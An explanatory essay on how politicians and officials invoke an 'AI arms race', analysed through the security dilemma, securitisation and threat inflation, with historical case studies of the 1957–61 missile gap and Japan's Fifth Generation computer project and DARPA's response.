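# How political actors use talk of an AI arms race

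## What an arms-race declaration is and what it is used for

In an arms race, rival states each build up weapons in response to the other's build-up. Britain and Germany ran one in battleships before the First World War, and the United States and the Soviet Union ran one in nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Since the mid-2010s, politicians, officers, company heads and campaigners have used the phrase for artificial intelligence (AI), usually with the United States and China in mind.

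An arms-race declaration is a public statement that an arms race exists, is beginning, or is going badly for the speaker's side. The speaker usually also wants something, such as a bigger budget, a change of government, a treaty, a new law, or the withdrawal of a law. This makes declarations hard to judge, because a general asking for money can give the same speech whether the race is the real reason or a pretext.

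### The security dilemma

An arms race can start without an aggressor. Suppose two neighbouring states, A and B, have 100 missiles each, and neither wants a war. A's generals fear a surprise attack that would destroy half their missiles on the ground, so A buys 50 more. B's generals can't tell what A intends, but they can see that A now has 150 missiles to their 100, so B buys 50 too. Both states have spent money, and they are level again. A's generals still fear a surprise attack, and B now has more missiles to carry one out.

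Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma. John Herz used the term in 1950, and Robert Jervis gave the usual definition in 1978: the steps a state takes for its own safety often leave other states less safe. Charles Glaser later pointed out that making a rival less safe is not obviously bad. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) explains Glaser's objection that a less secure rival may behave better, and that the trouble starts only when the rival responds. Even then, arming can be the sensible choice if restraint would leave a state open to attack. So whether a state should build depends on what the rival can do, how much it wants to do it, and whether it would agree to a limit, not only on whether it will build more in return.

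### Three uses for a declaration

James Lewis, who writes on technology for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), thinks most declarations are tools of political rhetoric and have little to do with any of this. He says they are used to press for more spending, to criticise those in office, and to appeal for measures against a perceived risk.

Two US defence officials cited by Scharre disagreed about whether the United States was in an arms race but drew much the same conclusion about what it should do. In 2020 Will Roper, then the US Air Force's chief equipment buyer, warned of falling behind in a "digital arms race with China" and urged the Pentagon to move faster. Two years earlier Michael Griffin, an under secretary of defence, had also wanted more investment in AI, but said that there might be an arms race and "we're not yet in it".

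The columnist Hal Brands (2025) used the term to criticize those in office. In *How the US Could Lose the AI Arms Race to China*, he granted that the United States was ahead but called its position perilous, in part because President Trump was "gutting policies that might hold Beijing back". In 2015, AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter warning that a global AI arms race was close to inevitable if any major power pushed ahead with AI weapons. They used the same term as Roper but took the opposite position, because they wanted to prevent the race.

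Lewis also asks how anyone would know who is winning. In earlier races, people could count battleships, missiles or bombs. These counts were incomplete, since a navy may handle its ships badly, but both sides had a common measure. AI has none. Analysts can choose among research spending, chip manufacturing, adoption by businesses and AI systems in military service, and they disagree on which of these matters for strategic advantage. Lewis concludes that "an artful selection can present whatever story one wants".

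In their literature review, *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, He and Heeks cite a count of notable machine-learning models that ranks the United States first with 61 and China second with 15. They also cite a 2024 index of governments' readiness to use AI, which ranks China 23rd. A speaker can use the first ranking to present China as a close rival or the second to present it as far behind. Lewis also chooses among measures. He calls company revenue and market share the most reliable measures of success, and these suit his view that the contest is mainly commercial.

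Lewis writes that AI "is not a weapon". It is software that dozens of private companies develop for profit, and the leading ones do not build arms. Good AI adds to national power only if people adopt it, reorganise around it and find an important use for it, and each of those steps can fail. He compares AI to the internet, which changed a great deal without anyone talking of an "internet arms race". Lewis accepts that the two countries compete. He says that China wants to overtake the United States and that neither side is willing to negotiate over security. But he argues that "arms race" misdescribes the competition and so leads to poor policy. He wants Washington to speed up its own research and stop trying to hinder China.

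Lewis says that declarations "usually" serve these three uses, but he offers no count. The uses are also very broad. Almost anyone who warns the public of a danger wants money, a change of leadership or some protective measure, including people whose warnings are sound. Showing that a declaration came with a demand therefore shows little. It is more revealing if the demand came before the evidence, or stayed the same when the evidence changed.

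### Does "arms race" fit AI?

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reaches a conclusion close to Lewis's by different reasoning. He starts from a definition that the political scientist Michael Wallace proposed in 1979. For Wallace, military spending in two or more states must grow abnormally fast at the same time, and their rivalry, rather than domestic forces, must drive the growth. The states' foreign and defence policies must also depend heavily on one another, and their capabilities must be roughly comparable. Wallace took growth of 4 to 5 per cent a year, after inflation, as the historical norm and placed arms races above 10 per cent, with some as high as 20 or 25. Other scholars use different thresholds or none, but most look for unusually fast growth in spending or forces.

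Scharre accepted that the United States and China arguably meet the conditions about comparable capabilities and entangled policies, but he thought military AI did not meet the one about spending. One estimate for 2020 put the Pentagon's AI research at $5 billion, about 0.7 per cent of its budget. Private companies were spending far more, but mostly not on weapons. The Pentagon's share was still roughly 1 per cent in October 2025, when Luisa Rodriguez interviewed Scharre for a podcast. He preferred the term "adoption competition", in which the advantage goes to whichever military works out how to use the technology.

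The figure has since changed. In the *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) from the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), the administration requests $58.5 billion for AI and for the networks that connect sensors and commanders across the services, about 4 per cent of a $1.45 trillion request. The department lists another $54 billion for autonomous and remotely operated craft. Counting all of those craft as AI raises the share to nearly 8 per cent, although a drone with a pilot on the ground may contain very little AI.

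Most of this money has only been requested. Of the $58.5 billion, $46 billion would pay for computing centres and other AI infrastructure, much of it government-owned. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) puts that $46 billion, along with $53.6 billion for drones and defences against them, in a $350 billion package outside the annual spending bills. Without the $46 billion, AI's share drops back to about 1 per cent. Congress had not passed the package by 12 November 2026, when Trump demanded that Senate Republicans move it "IMMEDIATELY" and accused Democrats of wanting to leave American troops weak. Mesa (2026), in *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"*, notes that the biggest obstacles had come from Trump's own party: House Republicans had offered $60 billion for defence, and the Senate had not voted on a budget resolution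 before the midterm elections. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* bill moves nearly $69 billion of the package into the regular budget, including $3 billion for the Pentagon's working group on autonomous systems.

The total military budget is a bigger problem for Scharre's argument than AI's share of it. By the Department of War's figures, the budget rose from $862 billion in 2025 to $1,009 billion in 2026, or 17 per cent before adjusting for inflation, and the 2027 request would add another 44 per cent. That growth is well above Wallace's threshold. But Wallace's definition also requires two states, and a rivalry that causes the growth. These figures cover only the United States, and some of the new money would replace munitions fired in its 2026 war with Iran or pay for barracks repairs. Wallace also excludes build-ups with domestic causes. If Lewis is right that declarations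 are mostly domestic politics, then a build-up that they bring about is not an arms race in Wallace's sense, however much it costs.

Lewis's other claim, that AI is "not easily made lethal", is less convincing now. Palantir's Maven Smart System uses AI to sort through intelligence and help officers pick targets. *Newsweek* reported in November 2026, in "How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI", that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during that war. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, while Palantir said there was no evidence of a fault in its software. Maven should count as part of a military's strength even though it is software and the missiles did the killing, just as radar counts when people compare two air forces.

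Several recent writers go further. Charles Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, expects AI to bring a "profound reordering" of what determines military power. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, sees two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. Security scholars have also begun to study the question. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) consider how relations between states would be affected by a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

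The phrase "AI arms race" fits some of what is happening. Targeting software and autonomous drones are military equipment, so a competition in them between two states could be an arms race in the ordinary sense. Chatbots and coding tools are not arms, even if an army can use the same underlying models. American military spending is growing at the pace of past arms races, but that alone does not establish an AI arms race with China. We would also need to know what China spends and how far each government is reacting to the other.

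Scharre rejects the arms-race label for military AI but still sees danger. He thinks the security dilemma is a better description, and he worries about two ways it could play out. First, if one side lets machines decide faster than people can, the other may feel forced to do the same even if the machines decide badly, and commanders could lose the ability to stop a war. Second, militaries may rush new systems into service. Scharre gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft whose managers were under schedule pressure and ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19 service members. An official who believes a rival is about to field an AI system has a similar reason to skip tests, even if the rival has nothing to field. Scharre therefore advises governments to avoid claims of an "AI arms race".

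### Securitisation and threat inflation

Two terms from international relations help describe what a declaration does. The first, securitisation, means presenting a matter as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures seem justified. Ole Wæver introduced the idea in the 1990s, and Barry Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set it out at length in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their account, a speaker names something that must survive, usually the state, and says that a threat to it is too urgent for ordinary politics. If the audience does not accept this claim, the speaker has only attempted securitisation.

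He and Heeks apply the idea to AI in a review of policy documents and 62 academic publications. In their reading, "AI cold war" and "AI arms race" differ from plain "AI competition" because they cast the other country as an external threat that calls for exceptional measures. They find a serious case for treating AI this way. Most AI has both civilian and military uses, AI spreads into every industry and is harder to contain within borders than missiles are, and governments and defence contractors are already investing in military versions. The critics in their review answer that such talk exaggerates China's abilities, serves technology firms that want less regulation, and makes it harder to cooperate on research and rules.

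Critics who say that talk of an AI arms race is exaggerated are alleging threat inflation, which means describing a danger as greater than the available evidence supports. Chaim Kaufmann used the term in a 2004 article on how the Bush administration sold the Iraq war. Trevor Thrall and Jane Cramer also used it in *American Foreign Policy and the Politics of Fear* (2009), where the standard is the level of concern that a disinterested analysis would justify. The precedent usually cited for AI is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, a supposed Soviet lead that turned out not to exist.

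Securitising a threat is different from inflating it. A government can securitise a real threat without exaggerating it, as most people would say Britain did in 1940. A claim is inflated if it went beyond what the evidence supported when the speaker made it, whether or not it later proved correct.

### Interest and truth

None of this makes a declaration false. An air force general benefits when people believe a rival is ahead, but a general who honestly believed it would also ask for money, so the request is weak evidence of whether the general believes it.

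As a hypothetical example, suppose a listener thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the rival is ahead, and that the general would give the warning 95 times in 100 if it were true and 80 times in 100 if it were not. After hearing the warning, the listener should put the chance at about 54 per cent (95 divided by 175), hardly more than before. The general's interest makes the testimony nearly useless as evidence, but it doesn't show that the warning is false. Only other evidence, such as satellite photographs, budgets and test results, can settle whether the rival is ahead.

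The same discount applies to people who deny that there is a race. A company that hopes to sell chips to China, for example, benefits if nobody believes in one. He and Heeks report that some critics of cold-war talk think the people who use it partly believe it. But people can sincerely believe in a threat that doesn't exist, so their sincerity doesn't show that the threat is real.

An outsider can ask the same five questions about every declaration, such as one that the candidate Andrew Yang made in a Democratic presidential debate in late 2019. Foreign Policy (2019) reported that he said the United States was "potentially losing the AI arms race to China right now".

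1. Who spoke? Yang was a businessman running for president, with a reputation as the technology candidate and no access to secret intelligence through any office.
2. To whom? The audience was Democratic primary voters watching television. A warning to a congressional committee with a budget to write is a different act, even in identical words.
3. With what demand? A candidate who says that the country is losing is asking for votes, whatever else the candidate may propose.
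4. On what evidence? Yang pointed to China's access to vast amounts of data and its heavy investment in AI research. Both were real considerations, but they are things that go into AI development. Neither shows whose systems worked better.
5. With what result? Yang left the contest in February 2020. The Pentagon's spending on AI grew in the following years, and it would be a mistake to give the debate remark any credit for that merely because it came first.

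## The missile gap, 1957–1961

Between 1957 and 1961, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry nuclear warheads between continents, and they called the supposed Soviet lead the missile gap. Unlike a lead in AI, a lead in missiles can be counted, and the US government has since declassified its forecasts and later tallies. In August 1960, US intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have between 50 and 200 ICBMs ready to fire by the middle of 1961, but it had only four. Meanwhile, the Air Force had used the gap to ask for money and the Democrats had used it to attack the president, which are two of the three uses Lewis describes.

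### From bombers to missiles

The forecasts grew out of an earlier mistake about aircraft. The journalist Fred Kaplan explains how in a chapter reprinted in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird's CIA collection on the affair. At a Moscow air show in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 Bison bombers. US Air Force intelligence officers assumed about twice as many existed. They estimated from the factory's floor space how fast it could build more, and assumed a second factory would follow. By 1956 the official forecast was that the Soviets could have 500 bombers able to reach the United States within four or five years.

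CIA economists then looked at the numbers painted on the Bisons' tails. They found 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none from 15 to 19 or from 25 to 29. The Air Force had assumed that the factory built the bombers in batches of ten. The economists inferred from the gaps that it built them in batches of five, which meant there were about half as many aircraft.

The two sides were still arguing when the Soviets announced a successful ICBM test on 26 August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October. In November the US intelligence agencies forecast in a new joint National Intelligence Estimate that the Soviets would have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if they rushed. The United States planned to have 65 by 1961. Kaplan says there was no solid evidence for the Soviet figure, and that Air Force officers had essentially replaced "bombers" with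 "ICBMs" and kept the 500. That number had matched how many bombers American planners thought the Soviets would need for a full attack, so the missile forecast was based on a guess about Soviet needs.

A committee of outside experts added to the alarm. President Eisenhower's National Security Council had authorised its work in April 1957 as one of several studies of fallout shelters and civil defence, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. More than ninety people took part. Their report, named after the chairman, Rowan Gaither, reached the council on 7 November, a month after Sputnik. It went well beyond shelters, warning that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy American bombers on the ground and leave the country unable to strike back. The report was secret, but its contents leaked, and in December the *Washington Post* ran a story headed "Enormous Arms Outlay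 Is Held Vital to Survival". The *New York Times* later reported that the government did not declassify the text until January 1973.

### The Air Force and Senator Symington

In late 1957, Air Force intelligence staff expected the Soviet Union to have 500 ICBMs as early as 1960, while the CIA expected 100, according to Greg Thielmann in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*.

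These figures reached Congress mainly through Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator who had been secretary of the Air Force and wanted to be president. One of his informants was Thomas Lanphier, a former assistant who now worked for Convair, the company that built the Atlas ICBM. In August 1958 Symington took Lanphier to see Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA. Lanphier told Dulles that the Soviets had tested far more ICBMs than the six the CIA had detected. Dulles asked an Air Force colonel to investigate, who found nothing to support the claim. One likely explanation was that Lanphier's sources were also counting tests of shorter-range missiles.

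Lanphier had a good argument, though. In Convair's experience, a missile needed at least twenty tests before it was ready for use, so a country that had run six could hardly field 100 missiles within a year or two. He concluded that the CIA must have missed some tests. Over the following months, Dulles and his staff concluded instead that the forecast was wrong.

### Forecasts and launchers

The agencies kept lowering their estimates, but slowly. The table below compares some of them with the number of launchers that later analysis established. The figures come from Bird and Bird, the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) and the September 1961 estimate, which the Office of the Historian published as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

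| Date and source of estimate | Soviet ICBM launchers, 1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960, agencies jointly | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| February 1960, Air Force | 185 | 640 |
| August 1960, CIA | 150 | 400 |
| August 1960, Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| August 1960, Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| June 1961, majority | 50–100 | 150–300 |
| June 1961, Air Force | at least 120 | 550 |
| September 1961, majority | 10–25 | 75–125 |
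| September 1961, Air Force | about 50 | about 250 |
| **Actual number** | **4** | **91** |

Estimates of the Soviet missile force fell sharply between June and September 1961 because the evidence had improved. The CIA's Corona satellites returned their first usable photographs in August 1960, and by the following summer analysts could see that many suspected missile sites were not missile sites. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, had also reported that Soviet claims of a large missile force were a bluff. With this evidence, the majority's forecast for 1963 was right. The Air Force had the same photographs, but its forecast was still too high by a factor of nearly three.

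The United States had been ahead throughout. Its first ICBM became operational in September 1959, four months before the first Soviet one, and Thielmann finds that it never had fewer ICBMs deployed than the Soviets. Soviet missiles did threaten Europe, however. The September 1961 estimate put 250 to 300 medium-range launchers in the Soviet Union, most of them within reach of NATO targets in Europe, and the agencies had hardly changed that figure from earlier estimates.

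### Why the estimates were wrong

The analysts mostly had very little evidence. The CIA had no officer running spies inside the Soviet Union. Its U-2 spy planes photographed the missile test ranges but not most of the places where the Soviets might have put operational missiles. In early 1960 an interagency group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only one, the test range at Tyuratam. That could mean there were few missiles or that nobody had looked in the right place.

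There were some clues that the Soviet missile force was small. CIA analysts calculated from American experience that building 500 missiles and their bases would take up to 500,000 construction workers, who would have been hard to hide. But the Soviets were still testing their first ICBM, the SS-6, and the analysts assumed that they would deploy it widely. The SS-6 was a poor weapon because its fuel could not stay in the missile for long and it needed an enormous amount of ground equipment. Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few and wait for a better model, but photographs could not reveal that decision.

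Forecasters also confused what the Soviets could build with what they probably would build. Thielmann points out that the Defense Department began estimating probable production only in January 1960. When the new defense secretary, Thomas Gates, explained the change, senators suspected that the administration had changed its method to make the gap disappear.

The armed services had money at stake. If the Soviets had more missiles, the Air Force would have more targets to hit and would lose more bombers and missiles in a Soviet first strike, so it could ask for larger forces on both grounds. In briefings, intelligence officers at its Strategic Air Command showed photographs of barn silos and medieval monasteries and suggested that the Soviets might be hiding ICBMs in them, a claim that would have been hard to disprove from photographs.

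The Army and Navy had the opposite interest, since money the Air Force didn't get might come to them. Their forecasts were the lowest and the closest to the truth. Kaplan says few people at the CIA or the Air Force took these forecasts seriously, in part because the motive was so obvious. Discounting what people say because they stand to gain can therefore mean dismissing the best forecast available. Still, even the Army and Navy expected more than ten times the true number for 1961, so self-interest can't fully explain the overestimates.

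The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, tried to mislead other countries about his missile forces. He announced in February 1959 that the Soviet Union had organised mass production of ICBMs, and he boasted that its factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". CIA analysts accepted the mass-production claim as fact that June. Khrushchev told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power.

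The JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* is a panel discussion among historians and a former CIA officer. In it, Timothy Naftali describes Soviet records, opened much later, which show that Soviet leaders feared an American attack and were short of money. In late 1959 Khrushchev chose to spend less on conventional forces and wait years for better missiles, and he bluffed to hide the weakness. The result was an unusual security dilemma, because the Americans were responding to missiles that didn't exist, and their response left the Soviets further behind.

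### Why Eisenhower could not publish what he knew

Eisenhower doubted the missile gap early. In 1958 he had an aide, Andrew Goodpaster, find out what had happened to the bomber gap, and Goodpaster reported that it had rested on false assumptions about Soviet factories. That August, Symington told Eisenhower that his intelligence agencies were misleading him. Eisenhower replied that Symington's sources could not know everything senior officials knew.

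He meant the U-2 flights and a radar in Turkey that tracked Soviet missile tests, but he could not say so. The flights violated Soviet airspace, and nobody in Congress knew about them. Air Force estimates kept leaking to friendly columnists such as Joseph Alsop, so newspaper readers saw the highest numbers without the reasons to doubt them.

The U-2 flights were no longer secret after the Soviets shot down one of the planes on 1 May 1960 and captured its pilot. Eisenhower could then have published photographs that gave good grounds for doubting the missile gap, but they would not have disproved it. They showed no missiles in the places the planes had covered, and the Air Force would have replied that the missiles were somewhere else.

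According to CIA historians, Dulles told senators at a closed hearing on 29 January 1960 that Air Force intelligence expected considerably more missiles than the other agencies did. Symington asked questions at the hearing, so from then on he, at least, knew that he was relying on a disputed figure. Kaplan, in the same collection, writes that nobody in the Senate knew how much the agencies disagreed, which can't be right for the whole period.

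### Kennedy's campaign

John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in his 1958 Senate race and again when he ran for president in 1960. He said the country was losing the "satellite missile race" because of "complacent miscalculations, penny-pinching budget cutbacks" and mismanagement. This was an attack on both Eisenhower and his vice president, Richard Nixon, who was running against Kennedy and could not reveal the secret evidence either. In October Kennedy said on television that the Soviets "are going to be ahead of us" in missiles in the early 1960s.

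Historians disagree about whether Kennedy believed in the missile gap. Day shows in *Of myths and missiles* that Dulles briefed him on Soviet missiles at Kennedy's home on 23 July 1960, which disproves the common story that nobody told him the truth until he took office. But the briefing may not have told him much. When Kennedy asked how the United States stood in the missile race, Dulles said that was a question for the Defense Department. Kennedy needed figures for both sides to know whether there was a gap, and the official forecast of Soviet missiles was still far too high. Day accepts that the uncertainty was real until 1961 and that Kennedy could legitimately side with the Air Force.

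Kaplan told the JFK Library panel that he thinks Kennedy believed the country was behind. Naftali found Kennedy's campaign arguments on defence confused, because Kennedy accused Eisenhower both of doing too little and of being too provocative. Thielmann quotes a judgment that Kennedy "chose to believe the Air Force numbers" over what administration officials told him.

Kennedy probably believed in the gap, because in 1960 even the CIA was forecasting a large Soviet force. But the forecasts did not justify his certainty. The highest was four times the lowest, and the administration denied that there would be a gap. Kennedy sometimes argued more carefully that nobody could be sure and that he would rather "err on the side of security", which would have been a sound argument whatever the satellite images showed.

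It is unclear whether the issue won Kennedy the election. Preble (2004), in *John F. Kennedy and the Missile Gap*, credits the victory largely to Kennedy's skill in exploiting the fear, and an essay published by the History News Network calls the issue decisive. Kennedy won the popular vote by about 113,000 out of nearly 69 million. With a margin that small, many other things could also have been decisive, including the 1958 recession, Eisenhower's poor health or the American rockets that blew up on the launch pad. The close result is not evidence that enough voters changed sides because of missiles.

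### What followed

The Kennedy administration began to play down the gap almost as soon as it took office. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, did so to reporters in February 1961. Edward R. Murrow, the broadcaster whom Kennedy had put in charge of the government's information agency, wrote in a memo that the gap was "a matter of limited significance although obviously important", given America's overall superiority, and mentioned the larger American bomber force as one reason (Murrow, 1961).

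Kennedy still won two additions to the defence budget within months, which together raised it by more than 15 per cent. Preble argues that his administration kept the myth alive to justify the build-up. Some of the increase had other causes, since Kennedy had also campaigned for stronger conventional forces. The missile programme is the clearer case. Kaplan told the panel that the White House wanted 600 Minuteman ICBMs, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted 2,000 and the Strategic Air Command wanted 10,000. McNamara settled on 1,000 and, when Kennedy asked why, said he could not get the Chiefs to accept fewer.

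So the demand continued after the evidence for it had gone, which is a reason to doubt the honesty of a declaration. But the build-up began before Kennedy took office. After Sputnik, the Eisenhower administration had started or sped up about a dozen nuclear attack programmes at once. McNamara was also cancelling bombers and other weapons, and he thought the generals would accept no deeper cut. Kennedy himself seems to have had doubts. In 1963 he repeatedly asked for a study of how the missile gap had come about, and Naftali suspects that he wanted arguments for buying fewer Minutemen.

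On 17 January 1961, three days before he left office, Eisenhower used his farewell address to warn against "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought, by the military-industrial complex", meaning the large permanent armed forces and the companies that supplied them. Naftali connects the warning to Eisenhower's frustration over the missile gap. Lanphier fits the description well, since he lobbied for high estimates of the Soviet missile force while his employer sold missiles. The influence could also be unsought. Gene Poteat, who worked on missile guidance at Bell Telephone Laboratories before he joined the CIA, told the panel that people in the industry really believed the Soviets had outgunned the United States. They worked on Air Force contracts and heard the Air Force's view.

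The alarm also led to programs that few people regret. In 1958 Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which paid for student loans and for better teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. That year the government also set up NASA and the Advanced Research Projects Agency, which later funded the network that grew into the internet. Eisenhower approved the Corona satellites in February 1958, four months after Sputnik, so the rush of spending helped pay for the photographs that later disproved the missile gap.

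People who defend raising the alarm can fairly point to these results, and those who later called for a "Sputnik moment" in AI had them in mind. But most of the results came in 1958, under Eisenhower, in response to a real satellite rather than the supposed missile gap. Better science teaching would have been worth having whether the Soviets had four missiles or 500, while the case for building 1,000 Minuteman missiles depended much more on the size of the Soviet force.

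## Japan's Fifth Generation computer project and the American reply, 1981–1993

In October 1981, at a conference in Tokyo, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) announced a ten-year project to develop "Fifth Generation" computers that could reason. Although the project was civilian and had not yet built anything, American researchers and officials soon cited it to ask for public money, much as others had cited Soviet missiles in the 1950s. By the end of 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had a new AI programme that would eventually cost $1 billion. Its director later admitted that he had presented the Japanese to Congress as the enemy, although he did not think their project was a major threat.

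### What MITI planned

An ordinary program lists the steps a computer must follow. MITI chose a different method, logic programming, in which people give the machine facts and rules and it works out what follows. Given the facts that Aiko is Ken's mother and Ken is Yumi's father, and a rule defining a grandmother, the machine could conclude that Aiko is Yumi's grandmother. MITI planned for the new computers to have many processors working on such problems at once, and for people to be able to use them in everyday Japanese.

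The computer scientist Ehud Shapiro (1992) recalled that MITI also wanted to raise Japan's prestige through original research, which would answer foreign accusations that the country lived off imported knowledge. In *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, Garvey (2018) puts the planned funding at $500 million and points out that MITI had no plans to make commercial products. According to Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, the project received 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million at 130 yen to the dollar. In 1982, when the alarm began, a dollar bought about 250 yen, so the same sum would have been worth about $217 million.

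### Feigenbaum and McCorduck's argument

The loudest warning came from Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor who had pioneered expert systems, which are programs that apply rules taken from interviews with specialists to tasks such as diagnosing blood infections. MITI's planners had consulted him, and in an invited speech at the Tokyo conference, he praised the project and called for more international collaboration. Garvey writes that Feigenbaum began touring American computer science departments at his own expense as soon as he got home, to warn them about the project.

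In 1983 Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, who had written a history of AI, published *The Fifth Generation*. They argued that knowledge would soon matter more to a country's wealth than raw materials, and that Japan, which had few raw materials, had to dominate the knowledge industry. They saw Japan's AI project as an attempt to become "the dominant industrial power in the world" and warned that the United States might end up as "the first great postindustrial agrarian society". They wanted a large national project in response and called it "essential to the national defense".

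The book's argument is weakest where it moves from a research plan to industrial dominance. It depends on MITI's success, and MITI could fail to lead the world in AI despite wanting to. American readers still had reason to take the warning seriously, because Japanese companies had already overtaken American ones in televisions, motorcycles and, more recently, memory chips.

Feigenbaum also had an interest in the outcome. DARPA had long funded his research, and he co-founded three companies, according to Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*. Garvey thinks Feigenbaum set out to revive AI funding, which DARPA had cut in the 1970s after researchers promised too much. In Garvey's view, researchers who could no longer win funding with promises could point to a threat instead.

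### What DARPA already wanted

*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) is the fullest account of DARPA's response. DARPA commissioned the history but withdrew support before Roland and Shiman finished it, so it is not an official version.

They trace the programme to Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office. Kahn believed that chips, computer design and AI were all ready for rapid progress, and that budget cuts in the 1970s had left good university researchers short of money. In autumn 1981 DARPA's new director, Robert Cooper, asked his staff for ideas, and Kahn proposed a big increase in computing research. MITI announced its project at the same time by coincidence.

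Kahn's first full proposal, written in September 1982, asked for between $648 million and $730 million over six years. By then Japan had become the justification for the spending. Kahn wrote that the Japanese planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general AI technology, and that AI was "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field".

In its published plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), DARPA asked for about $600 million over the first five years, starting with $50 million in 1984. The executive summary doesn't mention Japan. In it, DARPA argued that the armed forces needed computers that could cope with surprises, and that recent advances had made them possible. It promised the Army a vehicle that could drive itself, Air Force pilots a computer assistant, and the Navy a system to help manage battles. These applications were Cooper's idea. Kahn wanted to fund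 promising research and see what came of it, but Cooper thought Congress would only pay for something it could picture.

DARPA would probably have asked for more computing money even without Japan. Kahn had his own reasons for wanting it, and the Reagan administration was already raising defence spending quickly. Roland and Shiman consider it futile to guess whether the programme would have happened without any one of its causes, but they think Japan did more than anything else to sell it to Congress.

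### Selling the programme to Congress

Feigenbaum told the House science committee that reasoning machines were "the manifest destiny of computing". He suggested DARPA, which he compared to MITI, as one of the institutions that could respond. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, complained to Cooper that the administration seemed indifferent to "the Japanese threat". Battista said that Japan had beaten American carmakers and that computers were next. He thought DARPA should spend substantially more than the $50 million it had requested.

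Cooper and Kahn had visited Japan and come back unworried, because they thought the Japanese were far behind and had chosen the wrong technical approach. Cooper used the threat anyway. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he told the historians, adding that he had done so "unabashedly" in private talks with members of Congress. He also said he had gone to Japan to collect material for the argument. President Reagan signed the bill that funded the programme on 8 December 1983.

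This is stronger evidence of bad faith than anything in Kennedy's use of the missile gap, which he probably believed in. It still calls for caution, because Cooper was speaking years later, and Garvey notes that after the Japanese project failed, many Americans claimed they had never been afraid of it. Other officials seem to have been sincere. Richard DeLauer, Cooper's superior at the Pentagon, was especially worried about the Fifth Generation.

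The press also treated American research plans as responses to Japan. The engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, for example, described a new industry consortium as the "most direct business counter" to MITI's project.

### MCC, Alvey and ESPRIT

That consortium was the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). Michael Dertouzos, who ran MIT's computer science laboratory, had been phoning company presidents about the Japanese plan. Partly in response, William Norris of Control Data called a meeting of eighteen industry leaders in early 1982. MCC opened in September 1983 with nineteen member companies, by Roland and Shiman's count. Members paid to join, chose which research to fund, and had exclusive use of the resulting patents for three years. The research covered software, computer design, chip packaging and computer-aided manufacturing.

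The companies themselves paid for MCC, and many were wary of government money and the rules that came with it. Congress helped in 1984 by passing a law that cut the damages research partners could face in antitrust cases.

MCC's most ambitious project was Cyc, in which Douglas Lenat tried to write down the everyday knowledge people take for granted. Lenat estimated that this would take about 2,000 person-years. Communications of the ACM puts MCC's spending on Cyc at more than $500 million. That figure is hard to believe, since Roland and Shiman give $300 million for the whole consortium's first eight years. Cyc never became the general reasoning system Lenat had hoped for. It moved to a private company in 1994, and MCC closed in 2000.

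Britain first considered working with Japan. The Japanese invited it to take part, and a British delegation attended the Tokyo conference. But talks between the computer makers ICL and Fujitsu suggested that they could cooperate only in narrow areas. The British government then set up the Alvey programme, which supported British research in information technology, including expert systems, from 1984 to 1990. The European Community's programme, ESPRIT, paid for joint research across national borders.

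| Programme | Run by | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation | MITI | $417 million received, 1982–1992 |
| Strategic Computing | DARPA | $1.0 billion spent, 1983–1993 |
| MCC | Member companies | $300 million in the first eight years |
| Alvey | British government | $500 million budget |
| ESPRIT | European Community | $1.5 billion budget for five years |

The figures for Alvey and ESPRIT come from Garvey, who believes that DARPA's budget inspired the even larger European one and calls the result an "arms race" dynamic. The comparison is only partly right. Governments did raise spending in response to one another, but they were friendly, and only DARPA's programme was military. None of the programmes produced the thinking machines that had caused the alarm. Garvey complains that American computer scientists later called the Japanese project a failure without judging the Western ones by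 the same standard.

### What critics said at the time

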